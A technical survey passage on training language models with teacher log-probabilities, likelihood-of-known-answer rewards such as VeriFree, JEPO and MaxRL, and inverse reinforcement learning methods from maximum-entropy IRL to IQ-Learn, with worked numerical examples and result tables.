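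Cui and colleagues tested two remedies. The first ignores every response that reaches the length limit. The student still began to develop the same problems, but then recovered. Its average accuracy on four sets of competition problems rose from 10.2% to 13.2%, although only about 10% of responses still contributed to training. With the 8- and 30-billion-parameter teachers, the gains were 0.5 and 2.6 percentage points. The second remedy starts with a student already trained by cloning. This student never collapsed and reached 16.4%, partly because it started out better.

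These experiments covered only small models and mathematics. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), which first reported the collapse, gives two conditions for success: the models must have compatible ways of thinking, and the teacher must offer capabilities that the student has not met in training. The second condition is hard to reconcile with the coverage results, unless a new capability can mean reliably solving problems that the student could solve only occasionally.

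### Checking the teacher against the answer

The log-ratio does not directly measure whether a response is correct. A teacher may give low probability to a correct solution because it would have used another method, or high probability to a plausible mistake. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the final answers. It trains on a correct response only if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and on an incorrect one only if the teacher gives it a lower probability. This raised the average score on six benchmarks from 44.0% to 46.9%.

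Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward*, apply the same rule to individual tokens, setting the reward to zero wherever its sign disagrees with the final result. They report consistent gains over ordinary on-policy distillation. But the later paper by Lin, Long and colleagues concludes that information about correctness has little effect on distillation, so it is still uncertain how much these checks help.

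### Going beyond the teacher

With the plain log-ratio reward, the best the student can do is match the teacher. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, change the target by adding a reference policy π₀, usually the student before training. The student then maximizes

c E[log(π_E/π₀)] − KL(π‖π₀),

where c is the weight of the reward. With c = 1 the reference cancels and the objective is the ordinary reverse KL. In general, the optimum is

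log π = log π₀ + c (log π_E − log π₀) − log Z,

where Z normalizes the probabilities. The weight c is the reciprocal of the temperature λ, although Yang and colleagues write it as λ.

Suppose the reference chooses the first of two actions with probability 0.2 and the teacher chooses it with probability 0.6. The student then chooses it with probability 0.38 at a weight of 0.5, 0.6 at a weight of 1, and 0.70 at a weight of 1.25. At 1.25, the student has moved further from the reference than the teacher did, in the same direction. Yang and colleagues call this reward extrapolation.

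Multiplying the log-ratio of teacher to reference by 1.25 should help if the teacher was trained from the reference by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If that training reached its optimum, the log-ratio equals the original reward divided by the penalty's weight, minus a constant for each prompt. Scaling it up then has the same effect as training on the original reward with a smaller penalty. If the teacher did not reach the optimum, scaling also amplifies its errors.

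In the experiments, the student and teacher were the same size, and the teacher had gone through reinforcement learning on either mathematics or programming:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Teacher | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| On-policy distillation, c = 1 | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| Reward extrapolation, c = 1.25 | 48.0% | 62.1% |

The mathematics teacher reached only 46.9% after another 100 training steps, so its lack of training does not seem to explain the gain. With c = 1.5, training could become unstable and scores could fall. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student had begun to exploit tokens with misleadingly large log-ratios. Responses also became longer as c increased.

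Extrapolation also helped when the teacher was a much larger model. A 4-billion-parameter student improved from 42.6% to 45.3%, still below its teacher's 59.7%. In this case the log-ratio mixes what the teacher learned from reinforcement learning with the differences between a large and a small model. Using the teacher's earlier version as the reference worked better in a separate test, but that version is not always available and takes more compute to run.

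Xu and colleagues use the same family of targets with weights between 0 and 1. Their teacher is the student model with the solution to the problem added to its prompt. The target starts close to the reference and moves toward the teacher during training, which avoids a sudden change. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, this raised scores by up to 9.2 percentage points over ordinary self-distillation.

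For any weight other than 1, the exact optimum is hard to compute because Z sums over all responses. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines a similar target that combines several teachers. It proves that a token's correct probability depends on a value for the text that could follow, which is computed backward from the end, like the probability of future success. Xu and colleagues instead normalize at each token, which omits this value and so only approximates the optimum.

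### When following the teacher makes the student worse

A log-ratio measures agreement with the teacher, while an ordinary advantage measures whether an action helps the student succeed. *OPPO* (2026) similarly argues that a token's log-ratio acts as a reward, not an advantage, and does not account for the final result.

Suppose a student solves a problem by method A or method B, each half the time. It succeeds 20% of the time with A and 50% of the time with B, so its overall success rate is 35% and A has an advantage of 0.20 − 0.35 = −0.15. The teacher always uses A and succeeds 90% of the time. If the student learns to copy the teacher's choice of A before it can carry out the later steps, its success rate falls toward 20%.

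In *When to Follow the Teacher*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. In each of 512 student responses, they found the token where the two models disagreed most, replaced it with the teacher's most probable token, and let the student finish. The change turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%.

Their method starts from the forward KL on the student's own text, which raises the log-probability of each token in proportion to the teacher's probability of choosing it. They multiply each token's contribution by its advantage A(s,a) for the current student:

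Σ π_E(a|s) A(s,a) log π(a|s).

The student therefore learns to avoid method A in the example, even though the teacher always chooses it. The teacher's probabilities now determine how much weight each action gets, and success at the task determines whether the action becomes more or less likely.

Computing these advantages directly would require the student to finish the response after every possible token. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead estimate the whole sum from ordinary responses and their final marks. They weight each token by the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, capped at 4 so that rare tokens don't dominate. They also prove that a small enough exact update never lowers the student's expected reward. With the plain forward KL, the reward can fall even if the teacher is better than the student, and adding a separate reward for success does not always prevent this.

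With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a larger teacher, the method scored 35.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 32.1% for the forward KL and 32.6% for the reverse KL. When an 8-billion-parameter model learned from a copy of itself that had the solutions, it scored 52.1% with advantage weighting and 41.7% without. The methods used different sampling settings, so the weighting may not account for the whole gain. On one set of biology questions, a 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 36% to 32% with advantage weighting but rose to 44% with ordinary self-distillation.

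## The log-probability of a known answer as a reward

On-policy distillation needs a teacher whose probabilities we can compute. Often we have only questions and their correct answers, with no record of the reasoning in between. A language model can write its own reasoning before it answers, and we can reward each chain of reasoning by how probable it makes the known answer. With x as the prompt, z as the reasoning and y as the known answer, the reward is

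log π(y|x,z).

To compute the reward, the program stops the model at the end of its reasoning, appends the known answer and runs the model once over the combined text. The reward is the sum of the log-probabilities of the known answer's tokens. This method doesn't require checking whether an answer is right, so it also applies to proofs and essays.

### Two ways to raise the reward

The model in training also supplies the reward, so the average reward can rise in two ways. The model can write helpful reasoning more often, or it can give the known answer a higher probability after the same reasoning. The gradient has one term for each:

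E[log π(y|x,z) ∇log π(z|x) + ∇log π(y|x,z)],

where the average is over chains that the model writes. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, derive this formula. The first term is an ordinary policy gradient for the reasoning. To reduce noise, programs usually subtract the average reward of the other chains for the same prompt, so chains that score above average become more probable. The second term is behavioral cloning of the answer, with the sampled reasoning as part of the prompt. If the model writes no reasoning, only the cloning term remains.

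### Rewarding the probability itself

VeriFree, the method Zhou, Liu and colleagues introduce in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (2026), leaves out the logarithm and uses the probability π(y|x,z) as the reward. Suppose the model gives the known answer with probability 0.9 after some chain. If we instead sampled an answer and gave a reward of 1 for the known answer and 0 for any other, the average reward would also be 0.9. The two rewards therefore have the same expectation and the same expected gradient. Zhou and colleagues prove that VeriFree's gradient estimate is never noisier, because it averages over the possible answers instead of sampling one.

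The match is exact only if a single string counts as correct. A good checker accepts 1.6 when the known answer is 8/5, but VeriFree's reward leaves out the probability of writing 1.6. In *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026) let the model answer first. The reward is then the probability that the model would produce the known answer given its own answer, so an equivalent answer can get partial credit.

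Without the logarithm, the gradient is

E[π(y|x,z) (∇log π(z|x) + ∇log π(y|x,z))].

The cloning term now has little weight after reasoning that makes the known answer improbable, whereas the log-probability reward gives it full weight after every chain of reasoning. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a chain wrongly concludes that there are 7 apples when the answer is 6. The log-probability reward still trains the model to write 6 after this chain, and they suspect this teaches the model to ignore its own reasoning.

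On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, VeriFree did about as well as training with a separate model that checked the answers. With 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained with VeriFree scored 46.9% and the one trained with the checker scored 47.0%. The scores were 63.5% and 63.0% with 4 billion parameters, and 67.2% and 65.9% with 8 billion. The training data contained only answers shorter than seven tokens.

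### Why the signal vanishes for long answers

The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so it shrinks exponentially with length. Suppose a better chain of reasoning raises the probability of every token in the answer from 0.90 to 0.91:

| Length of the answer | Probability, worse chain | Probability, better chain | Gain in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 0.590 | 0.624 | 0.055 |
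| 500 tokens | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ | 3.3 × 10⁻²¹ | 5.5 |

The better chain makes the long answer about 250 times as probable, but the difference in probability is still far too small to train on. A right-or-wrong reward for an exact match has the same problem, since the model would almost never write those 500 tokens. The log-probability grows only in proportion to length, and dividing it by the number of tokens keeps long answers from dominating training.

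RLPR avoids the product by averaging the answer's token probabilities, so its reward in the example rises from 0.90 to 0.91 at either length. This average is no longer the probability of answering correctly. *NOVER* (2025) instead bases its reward on perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and needs only ordinary question-and-answer data. It reports a result 7.7% better than that of a same-sized model distilled from the much larger DeepSeek R1.

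### The mean of the logs and the log of the mean

Suppose the model writes one of two chains with equal probability. It gives the known answer with probability 0.9 after the first chain and 0.001 after the second. The average log-probability of the answer is (−0.105 − 6.908)/2 = −3.51. But the model's overall probability of giving the answer is (0.9 + 0.001)/2 = 0.4505, whose logarithm is −0.80.

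This is the lower bound that control as inference gives on the log-probability of success, where success means producing the known answer. The gap, 2.71 here, is again the KL divergence from the model's distribution over chains to its distribution given success. When the model produces the known answer, it has used the first chain 99.9% of the time, far from an even split.

The two quantities also differ in which improvements raise them most. Raising the second chain's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 1.15 to the mean of the logs but only 0.01 to the log of the mean. Raising the first chain's probability from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.05 to the mean of the logs and 0.11 to the log of the mean. Training on the average log-probability therefore strongly favors improving the model's worst chains, even when this barely changes how often it answers correctly.

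JEPO, a method from Tang and colleagues, treats the mean of the logs as a lower bound and tightens it by sampling several chains, averaging their probabilities and taking the logarithm of the average. In the example, the expected value is −3.51 with one chain, −2.15 with two and −1.21 with four, and it approaches −0.80 as the number of chains grows. The reward belongs to the whole group of chains, so assigning credit to each chain takes more work.

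### A comparison across short and long answers

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on two models with about 3 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. Two of the datasets, MATH and DeepScaleR, contain mathematics problems with short answers that a program can check. The other two, Alpaca (general instructions) and NuminaProof (proofs), have long answers that a program cannot check.

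The table shows results for Llama on MATH, with 32 chains per problem during training. "Greedy" means the model always picks its most probable next token, and "sampled" means it draws tokens from its own distribution.

| Training | Greedy success | Sampled success | Perplexity of the known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 |
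| Average token probability (as in RLPR) | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.0 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 |
| Cloning the answers, no reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 |

With greedy answers, all the rewards worked about equally well. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that rewards based on the known answer slightly outperform right-or-wrong rewards, but the log-probability did not always do so. It beat right-or-wrong rewards in three of the four combinations of model and mathematics dataset with 32 chains per problem, but in only one of the four with 4 chains.

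The log-probability reward gave much lower perplexity but also lower success when the model sampled its answers. Both results follow from the logarithm. When a model is confidently wrong, raising the probability of the right answer from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds only about 0.01 to a probability reward but 4.6 to a log-probability reward. The model therefore learns to keep some probability on every plausible answer, and sampling sometimes picks a wrong one. Kwiatkowski and colleagues think this is why log-probability rewards looked weak in Tang and colleagues' tests on MATH, and they found no clear advantage for JEPO with greedy answers.

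In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park (2026) also compared the two kinds of reward using greedy answers, with other data and Qwen2.5 models. Average accuracy on seven mathematics and science tests was 31.49% with a log-probability reward and 31.48% with a right-or-wrong reward. On four general-knowledge tests, the averages were 36.37% and 34.56%, respectively.

### How the reasoning disappeared

On long answers, the probability reward failed as expected. The log-probability reward succeeded, but the model almost stopped reasoning. These are the results for Llama on NuminaProof:

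| Training | Perplexity of the known proof | Average length of reasoning, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 |
| Probability | 3.62 | 470 |
| Average token probability | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 |
| Cloning the proofs, no reasoning | 3.04 | 5 |

The lengths include formatting tokens, so a length of 5 tokens means no reasoning. The models trained with log-probability rewards had in effect learned to clone the proofs. The same happened with Qwen and on Alpaca. On the mathematics problems with short answers, the reasoning also became shorter at first, but its length then recovered.

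Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the start of this decline to the untrained model. They sampled 1,000 chains for each of 100 problems and found that, within a problem, the known answer tended to have a lower log-probability after longer chains. Training therefore favored short chains from the beginning. With the probability reward on MATH, chain length and reward had a slightly positive correlation, and the chains did not shorten in this way.

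Penalizing short reasoning, or any departure from the original model, preserved the reasoning but made the known answers less probable. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tried first training the model to predict answers after its own reasoning. The reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the perplexity was no better than with cloning. Tang and colleagues eventually beat cloning on proofs with JEPO, after training about ten times as long and with larger batches. So reasoning may help with long answers, but training it takes much more computation.

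Perplexity is also a weak test of proof-writing. It measures how well the model predicts one particular proof, and a model could improve at this by learning the usual wording of proofs without becoming better at finding them.

### When long reasoning makes the rewards alike

Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, found a different problem with long reasoning. GRPO, a policy-gradient method often used to train language models, samples a group of chains for each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each chain's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so it can learn only from differences within a group. On MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, longer chains made the known answer's probability more similar between chains that ended correctly and those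 that ended incorrectly, and its spread within each group shrank.

Kao and colleagues support this with a theorem that long chains of similar length tend to receive similar rewards. The theorem assumes that the log-probabilities hardly vary from chain to chain, apart from an average effect of length. For chains of equal length, this amounts to assuming nearly equal rewards, so the measurements are better evidence than the theorem.

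Their remedy is to train less often on questions where the model is very uncertain, and to penalize longer chains when a whole group of chains is long and its rewards are close together. With this remedy, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 58.0% on seven tests, compared with 56.2% with RLPR, although its score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 43.4% to 40.7%. Such rewards can still be useful without the remedy. In earlier results that Kao and colleagues cite for a 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 53.6% with RLPR, 52.6% with a rule-based check of the answers and 49.4% with VeriFree.

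### Maximizing the log of the success rate

If a program can check the answers, we can also try to maximize the log of the mean directly. Let p be the probability that the model solves a given problem, counting every chain that leads to a correct answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward maximizes the average of p over problems. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called MaxRL that maximizes the average of log p instead. The gradient of log p is ∇p/p, so a problem that the model solves 1% of the time gets 100 times the weight it has in ordinary reinforcement learning.

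This gradient is hard to estimate when successes are rare. Tajwar and colleagues start from the series

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

Here (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k independent attempts all fail. The probability that at least one succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Taking gradients gives

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½∇pass@2 + ⅓∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term. With the first T terms, each problem has the weight [1 − (1 − p)ᵀ]/p, which approaches 1/p as T grows. The longer version of *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares this weight with those of other methods. For three success rates, the formulas give:

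| Method | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10.1 | 2 | 10.1 |
| MaxRL with 16 terms | 14.9 | 2.0 | 1.01 |
| Exact log p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |

GRPO also favors hard problems, but it gives just as much weight to problems that the model almost always solves.

The program does not have to estimate each pass@k separately, because the gradient of log p equals the average of ∇log π(z|x) over attempts, again conditioned on success. MaxRL samples N attempts, sums ∇log π(z|x) over the K that succeed and divides by K, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning divides by N. If none succeeds, the update is zero. Tajwar and colleagues prove that the expected update is exactly the sum of the first N terms. (The practical version also subtracts a baseline and covers N − 1 terms.) More attempts therefore bring the objective closer to log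 p, while in ordinary reinforcement learning they only reduce noise. *RL2ML* (2026) constructs other objectives between p and log p that their estimators also match exactly.

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where they could also maximize log p exactly. With enough attempts per image, MaxRL closely followed the exact method, while ordinary reinforcement learning made almost no progress even with 1,024 attempts. On a maze task, MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze beat an ordinary policy gradient with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128.

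They then trained language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts per problem. On four tests, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO with a single attempt. With many attempts, GRPO's models often solved fewer problems than the untrained models, while MaxRL's solved more in seven of the eight combinations of model and test. With a perfect checker to pick out correct solutions, MaxRL's models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts to match GRPO's.

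When a small model trained repeatedly on the same grade-school problems, the other methods reached their best single-attempt scores after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30. MaxRL also cannot learn from a problem on which every attempt fails. At a success rate of 1%, this happens in 85% of groups of 16 attempts. The log-probability of a known answer still distinguishes between failed attempts, because some make that answer more probable than others do.

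## Inverse reinforcement learning: recovering rewards from action probabilities

An imitator can copy an expert's choices without knowing what the expert wants, but the copy may be useless when circumstances change. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so past behavior gives little direct evidence of what Danes would do under a lower tax. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how economists inferred car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax and then simulated other tax rates. Inverse reinforcement learning similarly infers a reward from behavior and uses it to compute a policy for new conditions.

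### Learning what drivers avoid

The best-known method comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers. They describe each route by a list of features f, such as the miles driven on interstates and the number of left turns. The reward of a route is θ·f, the sum of its features multiplied by unknown weights θ. The probability of a route is then

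P(route) = exp(θ·f(route))/Z(θ),

where Z(θ) sums the exponentials over all routes between the same two points. This is the distribution of an agent that follows a softmax policy with λ = 1 in a deterministic environment, where a trajectory's log-probability equals its return minus the soft value of the starting state.

Ziebart and colleagues justify the exponential differently. Many distributions over routes would give the same average features as the drivers' actual routes. They choose the one with the highest entropy, because it adds no preferences beyond those the averages require. Dai and Du show that the highest-entropy distribution with given feature averages is always an exponential of a weighted sum of the features.

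To find the weights, we maximize the average log-probability of the observed routes, θ·f̄ − log Z(θ), where f̄ is their average feature list. The derivative of log Z(θ) is the model's own expected feature list, so the gradient is

f̄ − E_model[f].

Suppose three routes have zero, one and two left turns, and drivers take them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, so they average 0.4 turns. If turns have a weight of zero, the model predicts an average of one turn. The gradient is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so training makes the weight negative. At a weight of −1.06, the model gives the routes probabilities of 68%, 24% and 8%, which also average 0.4 turns, and the gradient is zero. The model doesn't match the exact frequencies because its only feature is the number of turns.

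Because the model matches the drivers' average features, it also matches their average reward whenever their true reward is a weighted sum of these features, even if the model's weights are wrong.

A road network has too many routes to list, so the algorithm works backward from the destination to compute Z for every state, and then forward to find how often the model visits each road. Ziebart and colleagues used GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles, on a map with more than 300,000 road segments. They tested the predictions on 7,403 trips:

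| Model | Route distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the distance correct | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | n/a |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | n/a |
| Softmax over ordinary Q-values | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Maximum margin planning searches for weights that make the observed routes better than all others by a margin. The softmax over ordinary Q-values models each turn as a noisy choice by a driver who expects to make no mistakes later. Its predictions can differ from those of the maximum-entropy model. Suppose three equally good routes connect two points, and two of them share their first road. The softmax gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third, because the soft value of the shared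 road is higher by log 2.

The gains over the simpler models were modest, but the approach scales well. Rawat and Rust report that a later system for Google Maps learned a reward with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%.

### Why random outcomes need a different entropy

Road navigation is nearly deterministic, since a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. For random environments, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the exponential of the reward by the transition probabilities, assuming that randomness has little effect on behavior. This is the same as conditioning on success, which made agents reckless.

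In inverse reinforcement learning, the mistake distorts the inferred reward. An agent with λ = 1 can take a sure reward of 1 or toss a coin for +3 or −3. If it evaluates the coin toss correctly, it gambles with probability 0.269. Under the 2008 model, the coin toss has a score of 2.31. An observer who knows the payoffs and uses this model would conclude that the sure reward is worth 3.31 instead of 1, because only such a high reward would explain why the agent gambles so rarely.

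Rawat and Rust describe the correction that Ziebart and colleagues made in 2010. They replaced the entropy of whole trajectories with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of the agent's actions:

E[−Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ)].

Maximizing this quantity while matching the expert's discounted features gives a softmax policy that satisfies the soft Bellman equations. The transition probabilities stay fixed, as they do in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The gradient is still the expert's features minus the model's.

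With unlimited data, matching features is also equivalent to maximizing the likelihood of the expert's actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that with a finite sample, this equivalence is guaranteed only in deterministic environments. In a random environment, the expert may have been lucky in the recorded trajectories. This luck changes the observed average features, so feature matching partly fits it, while maximizing the likelihood corrects for it. But feature matching is a convex problem, which makes the optimum easier to find, and maximizing the likelihood generally is not. The paper also shows that the error of feature matching, measured by the KL divergence between trajectories, falls in proportion to 1/n for n expert trajectories, while earlier guarantees typically fell only as 1/√n.

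### The same model in economics

Economists had reached the same equations two decades earlier. The dynamic discrete choice model that John Rust published in 1987 extends McFadden's model of a single choice to sequences of choices. In every period, the model adds new Gumbel shocks with mean zero and scale λ to the rewards r(s,a). Only the agent sees these shocks, and it takes the best action given them.

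The choice probabilities again follow a softmax, now over Q-values that satisfy the soft Bellman equations. Machine-learning researchers usually assume that the agent values entropy for its own sake, whereas in Rust's model the entropy bonus is the average shock of the chosen action.

Rust's method estimates the parameters of the reward by repeatedly solving the soft Bellman equations, computing the likelihood of the observed choices and adjusting the parameters. V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed in 1993 how to avoid solving the equations for every new set of parameters. The difference in Q-value between two actions is λ times the difference in their log-probabilities, so we can estimate it directly from the observed choice frequencies. To recover the rewards from these differences, we need to know the reward of one action in each state.

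The engine owner shows how this works. Suppose λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and we know that replacing an engine has a reward of −0.5 but not what it is worth to keep one. We see that the owner replaces good engines with probability 0.236 and worn engines with probability 0.488. A replacement always leads to a good engine, so

log 0.236 = −0.5 + 0.9 V(good) − V(good),

which gives V(good) = 9.44. The corresponding equation for a worn engine gives V(worn) = 8.71. For keeping a worn engine, the reward is the log-probability plus the present soft value minus the discounted next one, log 0.512 + 8.71 − 0.9 × 8.71 = 0.20. The same calculation for keeping a good engine, which becomes worn half the time, gives 1.00. Both match the true rewards.

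In larger problems, the researcher solves a few sets of linear equations once, instead of solving the soft Bellman equations for every guess at the rewards. But the estimates depend on observed action frequencies, which are noisy for rare actions. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira later reduced this problem. They used the fitted model to improve the estimated probabilities, then repeated the estimation.

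### Every reward that fits one policy

Without a known reward for one action, the policy is compatible with many reward functions. The soft Bellman equations give λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) and Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]. Combining them gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

We know π but not V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that we can replace V with any function g of the state:

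r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + g(s) − γE[g(s′)].

As with path consistency, g satisfies the soft Bellman equation for this reward because the probabilities sum to one. So g is the soft value and π is the optimal policy. Every reward whose optimal policy is π has this form for some g.

Take two states, A and B, with the actions stay and move. Moving always leads to the other state. We observe that the agent stays with probability 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B, and we know that λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Setting g to zero gives a reward equal to the log-probability, the log-policy reward. Setting g(A) = 0 and g(B) = 10 gives a very different one, the shaped reward:

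| Action | Log-policy reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | −0.223 | −0.223 |
| Move from A to B | −1.609 | −10.609 |
| Stay in B | −0.693 | 0.307 |
| Move from B to A | −0.693 | 9.307 |

Under the log-policy reward, moving from B to A earns a small negative reward. Under the shaped reward, the same move earns more than 9, but the agent leaves a state whose soft value is 10. The higher reward offsets the lost value, so both rewards lead to the same policy. The policy provides only two independent numbers, one per state, to determine four unknown rewards. The two remaining degrees of freedom are the values of g in the two states.

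The shared policy still determines some useful quantities. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) proves that the log-policy reward gives the correct difference in expected return between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. Starting from B, always staying has a return of −6.93 under the log-policy reward and always moving has −11.27. Under the shaped reward, the returns are 3.07 and −1.27. Shaping adds g(B) = 10 to every policy's return, so the difference is 4.34 in both cases. We can also predict what the agent would do if we removed one of its actions in some states, because all the rewards that fit the policy give the same answer.

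### What happens when the dynamics change

Now suppose that moving sometimes fails and leaves the agent where it is, while the reward of each action stays the same. An agent with the log-policy reward does not change its behavior. Its soft values are zero in both states, so it doesn't matter where an action leads. An agent with the shaped reward behaves as follows:

| Probability that moving works | Probability of staying in A | Probability of staying in B |
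|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.918 | 0.265 |
| 0 | 0.99997 | 0.0001 |

In the last row, both actions lead to the same state, so only the immediate rewards matter. In B, trying to move earns 9 more than staying and no longer makes the agent leave B, so the agent almost always tries to move. An observer who had inferred the log-policy reward would have expected it to try only half the time.

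The extra terms in the shaped reward are an example of potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Their shaping terms leave the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics. They attach −γg(s′) to the state that the agent actually reaches, so an agent whose move to B fails does not receive the penalty of 9 for arriving there. In the table, the reward depends only on the state and action, so the agent receives the penalty even when the move fails. This reward has the old transition probabilities built into it, so it can lead to a different optimal policy when the dynamics change.

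### What removes the ambiguity

We can also use the change that separates the two agents to identify the correct reward, by observing one agent both when moving works and when it always fails. Suppose that in B, the log-odds of staying are 0 in the working environment and −9 in the failing one. From the failing environment, we learn that the immediate reward for staying is 9 lower than for moving. In the working environment, the discounted future value must offset this difference, so 0.9(g(B) − g(A)) = 9 and g(B) − g(A) = 10. Only the level of g remains unknown, and changing it adds the same constant to every reward.

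Cao and colleagues prove the general result that two sets of observations determine the reward up to a constant if the agent has the same reward in both and the environments or discount factors differ in a way that separates present from future rewards. They give the exact condition as a set of linear equations. In the two-state example, any two different discount factors are enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also studies experts who share a reward but have different dynamics or discount factors.

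With real data, the environments must also differ enough for the estimates to be accurate. In the failing environment, the agent stays in B only about once in 8,100 visits, so estimating the −9 accurately would take a very long record.

If we have only one environment, we can restrict the reward instead. Economists often assume they know the reward of one action in each state, such as zero for not buying anything. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is far from harmless. In the two-state example, if we assume staying has a reward of zero, the observed policy implies that the reward for moving is −5.62 in A and 4.23 in B. If we instead assume moving has a reward of zero, the reward for staying is 0.95 in A and 0.43 in B. Both sets of rewards fit the data perfectly, but they lead to different predictions if moving becomes unreliable.

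Another restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. An agent's preference for moving can then come only from the difference between the soft values of A and B, so the log-odds of moving must be equal and opposite in the two states. The observed log-odds are −1.39 in A and 0 in B, so no reward of this kind fits. If the agent left B with probability 0.8, a state-only reward would fit, and it would be 1.54 higher in A than in B. Observed behaviour can therefore rule out this restriction, whereas assuming a known reward for one action always gives a perfect fit.

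A known deadline can also help. If the reward function is the same at every step and we know the terminal reward, changes in the agent's behavior as the deadline approaches can reveal the reward function up to a constant. Cao and colleagues show that this works only if the agent can reach every state and its actions have sufficiently varied effects.

None of these methods determines the temperature λ, because doubling λ and every reward together leaves the policy unchanged under any dynamics or discount factor. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore set λ to 1, which measures rewards in units of λ. To convert these rewards to money, for example, we would need to know how much money at least one difference between rewards is worth.

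### IQ-Learn

Many inverse reinforcement learning methods alternate between two tasks, adjusting the reward and finding a good policy for it. Adversarial methods do this with a classifier and a policy, and their training is often unstable. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid the alternation by learning only a Q-function. The Q-function determines the policy through the softmax, and it determines the reward by reversing the soft Bellman equation:

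r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)], with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a).

With λ = 1, the method maximizes

E_expert[φ(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)])] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)].

The expression inside φ is the reward implied by Q. The objective favors Q-functions that give the expert's actions high rewards. Its last term lowers the soft value of the starting states, which prevents Q from assigning high values to every action. The function φ limits the size of the rewards. A common choice is φ(r) = r − αr², where α is a positive constant.

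Without the limit, φ(r) = r and the method reduces to behavioral cloning. On the expert's trajectories, the discounted values of successive states cancel as before, and the objective becomes the average of Q(s,a) − V(s), which is the log-probability of the expert's actions. Adding any function of the state to Q would not change this objective. The squared term removes this ambiguity by penalizing large rewards, so the recovered rewards may not be the true ones.

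The limit also changes the policy. Suppose an expert makes a single decision and chooses one of two actions 80% of the time. With α = 0.5, the policy that optimizes the IQ-Learn objective chooses this action only 68% of the time. A smaller α brings the policy closer to the expert's.

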